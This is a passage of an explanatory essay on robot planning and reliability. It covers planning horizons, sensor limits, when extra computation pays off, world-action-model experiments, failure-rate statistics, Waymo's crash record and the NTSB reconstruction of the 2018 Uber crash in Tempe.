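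$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

Making the initial measurement ten times as precise adds $\ln(10)/\lambda$ to this time, however precise it already was. A standing robot that makes no corrections behaves much like a broom balanced on its end. If its weight is concentrated 1 metre above the floor, $\lambda$ is about 3.1 per second, so each tenfold gain in precision adds 0.74 seconds. A robot that measures its lean to within a millimetre can predict it to within 10 centimetres for about 1.5 seconds. Measuring to within a thousandth of a millimetre extends this to only 3.7 seconds.

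Robots stay upright because they keep taking new readings and correcting their balance before the error grows much. The limit on prediction therefore matters most when a robot can't correct its movement, as when it slips on wet tiles.

Even with perfect measurements, a learned model makes errors, and they accumulate when the robot uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose the model adds an error of $\varepsilon$ at every step, and the system multiplies existing errors by $L$. After $k$ steps the total can reach

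$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

or $k\varepsilon$ if $L=1$. For an error of 1 centimetre per step, this gives:

| Effect of each step on earlier errors | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 20% | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Leaves them unchanged | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Enlarges them by 20% | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

The same model can thus be reliable for 20 steps in one part of a task and useless after 10 in another. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a program that chooses a separate planning horizon for each state, based on the largest error that builds up around it, and learns these errors from experience. In experiments, it learned significantly more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. A household robot that worked this way might plan far ahead in an empty hallway but only a step or two ahead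 near a child.

### Why a shorter horizon can work better

A short horizon saves computation, but it can also lead to better choices. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, consider a planner that estimates the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each action in each state, then plans as if its estimates were exact. A discount factor $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Let $H$ be the horizon that counts when we judge the robot and $h$ the horizon it plans with. Written in these terms, their result is that with probability at least $1-p$,

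$$\text{loss}\;\le\;R_{\max}\left[(H-h)+2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_h|}{p}}\,\right]$$

The loss is the reward the robot misses by not following the best policy, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it falls as $h$ grows. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model, and it rises with $h$ and falls as the data increase. An intermediate horizon often gives the lowest total.

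$|\Pi_h|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon $h$ for some set of transition probabilities. A robot that considers only the immediate reward has one such policy, unless there are ties. With ten states, two actions and a long enough horizon, there are at least 256. The more policies the planner can choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because of a fluke in the data. Suppose the robot has seen the child beside the back door twice, and she stood still both times. A long plan that takes the pan past that door may look best because the model wrongly predicts that she never moves.

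Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 2 and 20 samples of each action in each state. When they scored the policies with the estimated model, longer horizons always looked better. In the real problems, performance first improved and then declined as the horizon grew. The best horizon was longer when the planner had more data.

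The experiments are stronger evidence than the formula, because for problems of this size with 20 samples per action, the formula allows a loss of more than 99% of the maximum at every horizon. But the test problems were easy for planners with short horizons. Each action led to a random selection of states, so its effects probably faded within a few steps. In a kitchen, a robot with a short horizon could walk into a corner that it can leave only by carrying hot oil past the child. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

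### Limits set by the sensors

A robot can't make up for missing information by computing longer. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) define a measure of how much task-relevant information a sensor provides. They prove that this quantity sets an upper limit on the expected reward from a single decision, whatever policy the robot uses, and they extend the limit to several steps by working through the task stage by stage.

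Suppose, for example, that a child is equally likely to be hiding on the left or the right, the robot must go one way, and its sensor reports the child's side correctly 80% of the time. The reading provides about 0.28 bits of the 1 bit of information needed for certainty. Fano's inequality, a standard result that Majumdar and colleagues generalise, then implies that the robot cannot avoid the child more than 80% of the time under any policy. The robot reaches this limit by going to the side opposite the one the sensor reports, so further computation cannot improve its chances.

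Looking again could help. The majority of three independent readings would be right about 90% of the time. But three images from the same angle are not independent, because they could all miss the child for the same reason, so the robot should move its camera between images.

Majumdar and colleagues calculated limits for a robot catching a falling object and for one avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor, among other examples. They compared the limits with the performance of actual controllers, which shows how much room for improvement remains. When a controller is already close to its limit, engineers should spend money on a better sensor instead of a faster computer. But to calculate the limit, engineers need to describe the task and the sensor's errors mathematically, which is difficult for a home they have never seen.

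### Good enough, and ready on time

In the 1950s, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time and information set a standard and take the first option that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. Our robot could accept the first path that keeps the pan at least a metre from the child. If 5% of paths qualify, it has a 95% chance of finding one within 59 random tries, whether there are a thousand paths or $6\times10^{14}$, so satisficing avoids the branching problem. But if only one path in a million qualifies, the robot would need about three million tries for the same chance. It would then need a model or some training to guide its search.

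The time available also varies. In the late 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a program that has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted and tends to improve that answer with more time. Sampling paths works this way if the robot starts with a fallback action and keeps the best path found so far. If the robot samples one path per millisecond and 5% of paths are acceptable, it has a 51% chance of finding an acceptable path within 14 milliseconds, 95% within 59 and 99% within 90. By contrast, an exhaustive planner interrupted at 59 milliseconds might have no path to return.

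A robot can also save computation by processing less of its sensor data. According to OODA Loop's *To be more useful, robots need to become lazier*, René van de Molengraft of Eindhoven University of Technology wants robots to ignore, by default, whatever they can safely overlook. This could save a lot of energy, but the robot must identify what is safe to overlook, which is the problem of relevance that Dennett's R2D1 failed to solve.

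### Whether to compute for another 100 milliseconds

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general rule for when a program should stop computing. They treat a computation as an action with costs and benefits. Its benefit is the expected improvement in the robot's choice, and its cost is the harm done by the delay. In terms of expected costs, the value of a computation is

$$V=\min_a C(a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_a C(a\mid r)\Big]\;-\;D$$

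where $C(a)$ is the expected cost of action $a$ on present information, $C(a\mid r)$ is its expected cost given result $r$ of the computation, and $D$ is the cost of the delay. The robot should go on computing only if $V$ is positive.

Suppose the robot is carrying the pan and sees the child ahead. Its engineers have assigned a penalty of 10,000 to a burn and 20 to an unnecessary stop. The robot estimates that walking on has a 0.5% chance of causing a burn, for an expected penalty of 50, so its best choice for now is to stop.

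The robot could instead spend 100 milliseconds on a better forecast of the child's path. Suppose the new forecast is equally likely to lower the estimated risk of a burn to 0.1% or raise it to 0.9%. At 0.1%, walking on has an expected loss of 10 units, so the robot should keep walking. At 0.9%, the expected loss is 90 units, so the robot should stop, which loses 20. The average loss is 15 units, 5 less than if the robot stops immediately.

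Whether the 5 units justify the delay depends on how far away the child is. The robot keeps walking while it computes, so if she is running toward it, the gap shrinks by 25 centimetres. If she is 3 metres away, this might add a one-in-100,000 chance of a burn, an expected loss of 0.1 units, and the robot should compute. If she is 1 metre away, it might add a one-in-500 chance, an expected loss of 20 units, and the robot should stop at once. The break-even point is an added risk of one in 2,000.

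A more accurate forecast can also be useless, because it may not change what the robot does. Suppose the two possible results were 0.4% and 0.6%. Walking on would then carry an expected loss of 40 or 60 units, so the robot would stop in either case and the 100 milliseconds would be wasted.

### The cost of deciding how long to compute

An obvious objection to this rule is that the robot also needs time to calculate whether a calculation is worthwhile. It could first work out whether to spend that time, but then it would face the same question again, and so on without end. The robot in the example also already knew how likely the forecast was to change and by how much. Finding that out exactly could take as long as making the forecast.

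Russell and Wefald accept that the exact calculation takes too much computation, so they use approximations. For example, the program can evaluate each computation as if it were the last one before acting, and it can use past experience to estimate how much such computations usually help. For our robot, engineers could measure during training how often an extra 100 milliseconds changed the decision in similar scenes, and store the results in a table. Looking up a number and comparing it with the harm from delay might take a tenth of a millisecond, far less than the many wasted 100-millisecond calculations it avoids. The regress ends because the engineers decide to end it there, and the robot uses the table without evaluating it. However, the table may be wrong in an unfamiliar setting, and the robot would then stop computing too early or too late.

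Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, respond in a more fundamental way, by changing what engineers should optimise. A perfectly rational robot would always take the best action, which is usually impossible. A bounded-optimal robot runs the best program that its computer can run. For a machine $M$, that program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

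where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that fit on the machine and $V$ is the expected performance of program $l$ in the class of environments $E$. Delays count automatically, because a slow program scores badly in a kitchen where things happen quickly. The best program might include a step for deciding how long to compute, but only if that step improves the overall score.

Suppose engineers have a fast program that takes 50 milliseconds and chooses correctly 90% of the time, and a slow one that takes 400 milliseconds and chooses correctly 99% of the time. In four situations out of five the robot has at least 500 milliseconds, and in the fifth it has only 100. The fast program alone succeeds 90% of the time, and the slow one alone succeeds about 79% of the time because it finishes too late in the fifth situation. Running the fast program first and then the slow one if time remains succeeds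 about 97% of the time. The engineers can work this out beforehand, so the robot doesn't have to deliberate about which program to run.

Finding the best possible program can be much harder than this, but Russell and Subramanian prove that it is feasible for certain simple designs. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if running it on a computer faster by some constant factor would make it match the best program. They also claim that AI can usefully be characterised as the study of bounded optimality, but add that this claim may not hold up over time.

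Bounded optimality convincingly answers the regress, since someone has to choose the robot's program anyway and can do so without a deadline. It helps much less with reliability. Even the best program a given computer can run could still spill hot oil once a month, and to optimise for unfamiliar settings, engineers would have to specify in $E$ what those settings are like.

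## Whether a robot has to predict while it acts

An engineer who holds the first view would have a robot predict before it moves, while one who holds the third would rely on training and run only a fast policy. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't show which approach is right, because a policy can contain a world model that the robot never runs forward. Earlier experiments didn't help much either, because robots that predicted usually also differed in size and training data from those that didn't. In 2026 several groups compared policies that were almost identical apart from their use of prediction.

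### World action models

Most of these comparisons use world action models, which generate future video together with the robot's movements. Engineers start with a network that can already generate video, add a smaller network for movements, and train both on robot recordings. Like π0, the networks start from random numbers, or noise, and take about ten passes to produce each output. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the usual design as

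$$p(a\mid o,\ell)=\int p(v\mid o,\ell)\;p(a\mid o,\ell,v)\,dv$$

where $o$ is the present image, $\ell$ the instruction, $v$ the future video and $a$ the movements. Told to put the pan in the sink, the robot generates a video of the pan arriving there, and then movements that fit the video.

The robot predicts without planning, because it follows the future it has generated instead of comparing it with others. That future shows roughly what the people in the recordings would have done next, not what would happen if the robot did something else.

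Generating video takes a lot of computation, because video contains far more numbers than a set of movements. Fast-WAM therefore learns to predict video during training but doesn't predict it while acting. Its action network receives only what the video network computes from the current image. The training is meant to teach the network how objects behave and to store that knowledge in its parameters.

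On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two arms, Fast-WAM succeeded 91.8% of the time. Two versions that predicted the future while acting succeeded 90.6% and 91.3% of the time, and a version that was never trained to predict video succeeded 83.8% of the time. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to compute a set of movements, compared with 810 for the slowest version. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly during training, which supports the third view.

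However, the simulated tests closely resembled the training. Even the scenes that RoboTwin randomises had counterparts among the training recordings. According to *UniWAM*, Fast-WAM's success fell from 70.2% in tidy scenes to 1.2% in randomised ones when it had trained only on tidy scenes. (We can't put this down to the missing future, because the models in that comparison differ in many other ways.)

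### The same policy with and without a future

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* They compared two policies with the same pretrained five-billion-parameter video network, a one-billion-parameter action network, the same data and the same amount of training. The policies differed only in whether the action network could read the part of the video network that represents the future. One policy generated a full prediction of the future while acting, and the other, like Fast-WAM, skipped that step.

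Zhou and colleagues tested the policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups, and on a variant that changes details such as the camera angle, lighting, background and wording. To test performance on new tasks, they trained each policy on three groups and tested it on the fourth.

| Test | Success with a generated future | Success without a future |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
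| Changed surroundings | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40–50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks seen only in video | 69.9% | 5.9% |

So Yuan and colleagues were right about familiar tasks, but their result doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

The 64-point gap in the last row shows that prediction is a good way to use video of a new task, but it doesn't measure how much foresight helps in general. The videos had no record of the robot's commands, so only the video network could learn from them. An action network that has learned to turn a represented future into movements can use whatever future the video network supplies for the new task. The other policy's action network has no access to that future, so it can't use most of what the video network learned about the task.

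### Why one pass is nearly enough

Zhou and colleagues then took the policy that generates future frames and, without retraining it, ran its video network for one pass instead of ten. In that pass, the network received only noise in place of future frames. On one group of tasks, this policy still beat the policy that generates no future frames by 26 points in changed surroundings and by 90 points on new tasks seen only in video. The remaining nine passes added at most 1.8 points in any of the four tests.

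The training method suggests why. If $y$ is the true future and $\epsilon$ is noise, the video network receives a mixture

$$y^{\tau}=(1-\tau)\,y+\tau\,\epsilon$$

and learns to output $\epsilon-y$, the direction that leads from the future to the noise. The robot follows it backward to generate video. On the first pass $\tau=1$, so the mixture contains no information about the future. The network's best possible output is then

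$$\epsilon-\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid o,\ell\,]$$

where the second term is the average of all the futures that could follow from the present image and instruction. To produce even this blurred average, the network has to estimate where the arm and the pan are going. The action network reads the video network's internal numbers during this calculation, and it apparently doesn't need the sharp picture that the later passes produce.

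Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version with zeros in place of the noise, success on new tasks seen in video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. They suggest that the pretrained video network works well only with the kind of noisy input it learned from.

The researchers built a policy called Simple-WAM that always uses one pass, and gave it pure noise in half of its training examples. It succeeded 79.5% of the time in changed surroundings, compared with 67.7% for full generation. They argue that a strange camera image can spoil a generated video but cannot spoil pure noise. On new tasks seen only in video, Simple-WAM scored 73.6% in LIBERO, but full generation did slightly better in RoboTwin, at 47.3% to 44.5%.

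Zhou and colleagues measured the delays on a desktop graphics card. The table shows how far a robot moving at one metre a second travels during each delay, and how much closer it and a child get if the child is running toward it at two metres a second.

| Method | Delay | Distance the robot covers | Gap lost to the running child |
|---|---|---|---|
| No future | 62 ms | 6 cm | 19 cm |
| One pass | 75 ms | 7 cm | 22 cm |
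| Full generation | 287 ms | 29 cm | 86 cm |

Full generation runs the video network nine more times than the one-pass method, at about 24 milliseconds each. The single pass takes 13 milliseconds longer than predicting no future, in which time a robot moving at one metre per second travels just over a centimetre. How often the robot uses a new image can matter more than either delay. These policies output 32 movements at a time, and if the robot carried out all of them at 50 a second before using a new image, it would travel 64 centimetres. An onboard computer would probably also be slower than the desktop card.

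### Real robots and larger training sets

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real two-armed robot that stacked bowls, stored blocks and arranged objects in order. They scored each task by the average share of its steps that the robot completed over 30 runs.

| Test | No future | One pass | Full generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.6% | 85.3% | 87.0% |
| Changed surroundings | 25.2% | 69.2% | 68.3% |
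| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 37.2% | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| One new task seen only in video | 10.0% | 87.8% | 68.9% |

The pattern matches the simulations, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to LIBERO. One pass and full generation differ only slightly except in the last row, which is based on a single task.

Zhou and colleagues caution that these results come from a video network of five billion parameters without large-scale pretraining on robot data. It is not known whether they hold for larger networks or with such pretraining. The pretraining caveat is serious because π0.5, a successor to π0 that had such pretraining and generates no video, scored 84.4% in changed surroundings, ahead of Simple-WAM. More robot data may therefore provide some of the same benefit as prediction. UniWAM, which has large-scale pretraining and also predicts video, has a reported score of 92.6%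 on the same tests, but nobody has compared it with a version of itself that lacks video prediction.

A separate group, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result in *Faster-WAM*. In changed surroundings, success rates were 49.1% without a future, 66.3% with full generation, and 73.6% for their own policy, which also makes a single pass over noise. Their policy had a new internal design, but a version with that design and no future reached only 51.0%, so the gain probably came from the future rather than the design. When a real robot picked strawberries under unfamiliar conditions, the three policies had success rates of 45.6%, 55.6% and 71.1%, in the same order.

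Faster-WAM was even quicker than Fast-WAM, taking 253 milliseconds rather than 321 on the same graphics card, because its action network uses the video network at only 8 of its 30 layers. A policy can therefore use a prediction and still respond sooner than one that doesn't. Other methods aim to reduce the computation further. *WAMotor* (2026) reuses results from earlier passes, and *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) replaces future video with a compact code for the intended movements.

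### When one blurred future may not be enough

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) used more varied data, recorded from a robot arm in 564 real scenes. On unseen tasks, the Fast-WAM design, which acts without first generating the future, succeeded 9.2% of the time in simulation and 13.3% on a real robot. A policy that first generated the future succeeded 96.7% and 80.0% of the time. On the real robot, Fast-WAM often put one block in a bowl, but in 20 trials it never put in all three.

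They also found that a policy that learned from one pass over random noise did well on LIBERO tasks but fitted the more varied recordings poorly. When demonstrators go around the child on different sides, the single pass gives the action network a blend of the two paths, but the network is trained to reproduce only one of them.

Kapoor and colleagues solve this by working backward during training, from the recorded future to the noise that would have generated it. They also train the video network to go from noise to future in one step. The action network then learns from a signal that corresponds to the path the demonstrator took. While acting, the robot draws fresh noise, which selects one of the possible futures, and makes a single pass. This policy succeeded 93.3% of the time in simulation, and a variant reached 85.0% on the real robot. The delay was about a sixth as long as with full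 generation.

Their one-pass policy differs somewhat from Simple-WAM, which trains its video and action networks together and on pure noise, so it is still unclear whether ordinary noise is good enough for varied data. This question matters more in a kitchen with people in it, where several futures are usually possible, than on a tabletop.

None of these methods worked well when objects started in new positions. In Kapoor and colleagues' LIBERO tests with new positions, no policy succeeded more than 12.3% of the time, whether or not it used a predicted future.

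### Robots that search over predicted outcomes

Other robots do plan while acting. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2025, plans with compact descriptions of the future instead of video, much as LeCun proposed. Given a picture of the goal, the robot tries out many possible movements in its world model and keeps refining those whose predicted results come closest to the picture. This took about 16 seconds per action, long enough for a robot walking at one metre a second to cover 16 metres.

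*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) generates video but tries far fewer candidates. A vision-language model proposes a step, such as moving a can over a basket. Software calculates where the arm's joints would go and draws them as a skeleton. A video network then generates what the cameras would show. If the can hits the rim in the generated clip, the vision-language model raises the target. The robot can then generate clips for several nearby targets and pick the best.

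Zhang and colleagues compared this system with the same planner without the imagined outcomes. It had the same vision-language model and the same trained skills, and could reason at greater length in words. In simulation the success rates were:

| Type of task | No imagined outcomes | One imagined clip | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two practised tasks in sequence | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| Objects in new places | 38% | 66% | 82% |
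| New tasks | 40% | 65% | 78% |

On a real robot that had to put cans into a basket, predicting outcomes raised the success rate from 10% to 65% over 40 trials. Without these predictions, the robot kept hitting the rim. Policies such as π0.5 had a success rate of 0% on the real robot and at most 10% in any simulated setting.

The delays are much longer than those of world action models. On a data-centre graphics card, a clip of 20 frames, about one second of predicted motion, takes 17 seconds to generate. Checking and correcting one proposal takes around 30 seconds and gains 16 to 28 points. Searching over nearby targets takes two to three minutes and gains 13 to 16 more. The robot plans only at the start of each stage of a task, so these delays don't occur at every movement.

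Some of the gain on new tasks may come from extra information rather than from predicting while acting. Before the real-robot trials, Zhang and colleagues trained the video network on ten failed attempts to put a can in the basket. The planner without imagined outcomes learned nothing from those failures. A fairer comparison would have shown it the recordings, since it may only have needed to know to lift the can higher. This objection doesn't apply to the tests with objects in new places, where the video network had trained only on the original layout.

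Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why search should help with many tasks. If a robot learns that a pan slides on a wet surface, it can use this in every task that involves pans, whereas a demonstration mainly shows how to do one task. They prove that in simplified problems the planner's guarantee doesn't get worse as tasks are added, while in the worst case an imitator needs more demonstrations for each new task. But the planner must judge success at tasks it has never done, and here it uses the vision-language model to do that.

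### When prediction repays the delay

The third view is right for a practised task in a familiar room, where predicting while acting gains almost nothing. When the surroundings or the task are new, a household robot should normally make one pass over an undeveloped future, because this often gains ten points or more and the delay amounts to about a centimetre of travel. Full video generation adds another 21 centimetres, and in most of the matched tests it does no better than a good one-pass method.

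Search is worth the delay when the scene is unlikely to change in the meantime and a mistake would be hard to undo. Before our robot lifts the pan, it could spend 30 seconds checking whether the handle will clear the tap. If a child runs toward the robot while it is carrying hot oil, generating even one predicted clip would take far too long.

The evidence is weakest for that second situation, because in these tests the objects stay still until the robot touches them. Researchers could build one policy in several sizes, with and without large-scale robot pretraining, and test each version with no prediction, a single pass of the prediction model, a fully generated future, or a search over possible futures. A simulated child would run into the robot's path with between half a second and five seconds of warning, and would sometimes be equally likely to go left or right. Each trial would run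 twice, once with the world paused while the robot computes and once without the pause. The paused trials would show how much prediction helps, and the difference between the two would show how much the delay hurts. If full generation or search avoided more collisions only in the paused trials, a faster computer would be worth buying. If neither helped even in the paused trials, the money would be better spent on sensors or training.

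## What limits reliability in unfamiliar settings

A robot that burns a child in an unfamiliar kitchen may have computed too slowly or had too little practice in similar kitchens. Its camera may also have missed the child, or its engineers may have given it a bad rule about when to stop. Each fault needs a different repair. A faster computer, for example, would not correct a bad rule. Engineers therefore need evidence about what went wrong, but serious failures are so rare that even measuring how often they happen takes many hours of use.

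### Small failure rates over many steps

Suppose carrying the pan to the sink takes 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success whatever happened before. The chance that all of them succeed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For the whole trip to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

The problem is smaller if the robot can correct its mistakes. If it notices nine out of ten failed steps and gets one more try at each of those, again with a 99% chance, the whole trip succeeds about 90% of the time. Without second tries, halving the failure rate of every step would give the trip only a 61% chance of success. But a second try helps only if the first failure did no lasting harm, so it may not help after the robot spills oil from a pan, for example.

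### How much use it takes to show that failures are rare

If a robot fails with probability $p$ on each trip, its chance of completing $N$ trips without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. So after $N$ flawless trips, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/N$.

The robot with the pan must fail no more than once in 109,000 trips, so engineers would need about 327,000 flawless trips to show that it meets this standard. One robot making three trips a day would take 300 years, and 300 robots would take one year. A single spill would raise the number of trips needed to about 517,000.

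The calculation is valid only if the trips are independent and come from the settings in which people will use the robot. Suppose one home in 1,000 has a glass door that the robot can't detect. If the 300 robots each spend the year in a different home, there is a 74% chance that none has such a door. The engineers could then record 327,000 flawless trips without discovering the defect. For unfamiliar settings, the number of different homes matters more than the number of trips.

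In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires data on roughly 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some safety claims would need hundreds of billions of miles, so companies can't establish safety by test driving alone before they put cars on the road. Strictly, the count should restart whenever a company changes the software in a way that affects safety.

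### Robots in strangers' homes

Tests of household robots are far smaller. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in three homes that were not in the training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The model had been trained on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 other homes, and on much more data from other robots and the web. The robots could do the chores, but not reliably.

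In another experiment, the company trained versions of the model on different numbers of homes and tested them in homes they had not seen. Scores rose with the number of homes, so a lack of varied experience explains much of the weakness of the versions trained on only a few. But with 104 homes, the model did about as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes, so lack of varied experience can't explain most of the failures that remained.

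Robots also fail often in tests run by outsiders, even on tasks they have practised. In RoboChallenge, the organisers run other groups' models on their own robots. π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of 300 trials there in late 2025, after separate training for each of 30 tabletop tasks. In January 2026 Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, reached about 50%. Robots score low on long tasks even when each step usually goes well. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 used 50 long household tasks in simulation and supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The winning team built on π0.5 and scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

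RoboArena comes closer to testing unfamiliar settings. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own scenes and instructions, ran two policies in each without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies. Developers can't pick convenient tasks in such a test, but the ranking doesn't measure how often the best policy would fail.

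These scores date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may do better, as GEN-1's self-reported 99% success rate on practised tasks suggests. But even 300 flawless trials would show only that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts. Handling hot oil safely requires a failure rate about a thousand times lower than that.

### The safety record of driverless taxis

Cars have a much longer record. Waymo reports that its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. For less severe crashes, Waymo's figures imply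 roughly these numbers:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and chance could have made it lower or higher. Allowing for this, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the figure for human drivers is right.

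Waymo calculated the human crash rate from police records and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury crash rate to compensate. Even without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, rather than 82%.

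In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, independently reviewed reports of driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024. They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers. Only one crash involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo's taxis were safer around either group.

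Teoh and colleagues note that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. They add that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics object to comparing new cars that have expensive sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars. These critics think much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking.

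There is strong evidence that these taxis are safer than average drivers where they operate, but they operate only in restricted places. The taxis in the data drove on city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and both comparisons leave out freeways. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that it hardly ever snows in these areas and that Waymo couldn't match human and taxi driving by time of day. Injury rates in Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the least, are similar to those in the other cities, so its methods work in more than one place. But Waymo maps each new city before its taxis carry passengers there, whereas a household robot may have to start work in a home nobody has prepared.

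### The Tempe crash, second by second

A crash rate combines the effects of computation, experience, sensors and design. Investigators can sometimes separate these effects for a single crash if the car recorded what its software was doing.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

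| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
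| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, though now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, the list of the object's past locations. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new.

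A program needs at least two positions of an object to estimate how fast it is moving sideways. If the woman walked at 1.4 metres per second, she moved almost 4 metres between the readings at 5.2 and 2.5 seconds, nearly the width of a lane. A program that had kept both positions could have predicted, with one subtraction and one division, that she would cross in front of the car.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed she would cross, because Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could predict such a crossing only from the pedestrian's observed movement, and only while the classification stayed the same. Yet the company was familiar with such crossings. According to the NTSB, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had sometimes encountered people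 crossing there, and operator training covered such encounters.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that this would no longer work. Uber had set it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the danger, or the operator could take over. The software didn't warn the operator when the second began, and she had been looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show.

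When the second ended, the software still didn't brake hard. Uber had designed it to do so only if braking within its limits would prevent the collision, and by then it was too late for that. Instead, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

### What a faster computer would have changed

The car's records contain an entry about every tenth of a second. If a faster computer had recognised the emergency a tenth of a second earlier, the one-second suppression would also have ended a tenth of a second earlier, and the car would have hit the woman at nearly the same speed.

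The NTSB's figures put the car about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. We can use them to estimate how fast the car would have been going at impact under different rules:

| Change | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Braking at once, within Uber's limits | 35 mph |
| The same, with the emergency recognised 0.1 seconds earlier | 33 mph |
| Braking at once, with the faster build-up Uber later allowed | 23 mph |
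| The car's full braking force at once | Stops just short of her |

(The last row ignores the time real brakes take to reach full force.) The braking rules made far more difference than a tenth of a second of computation.

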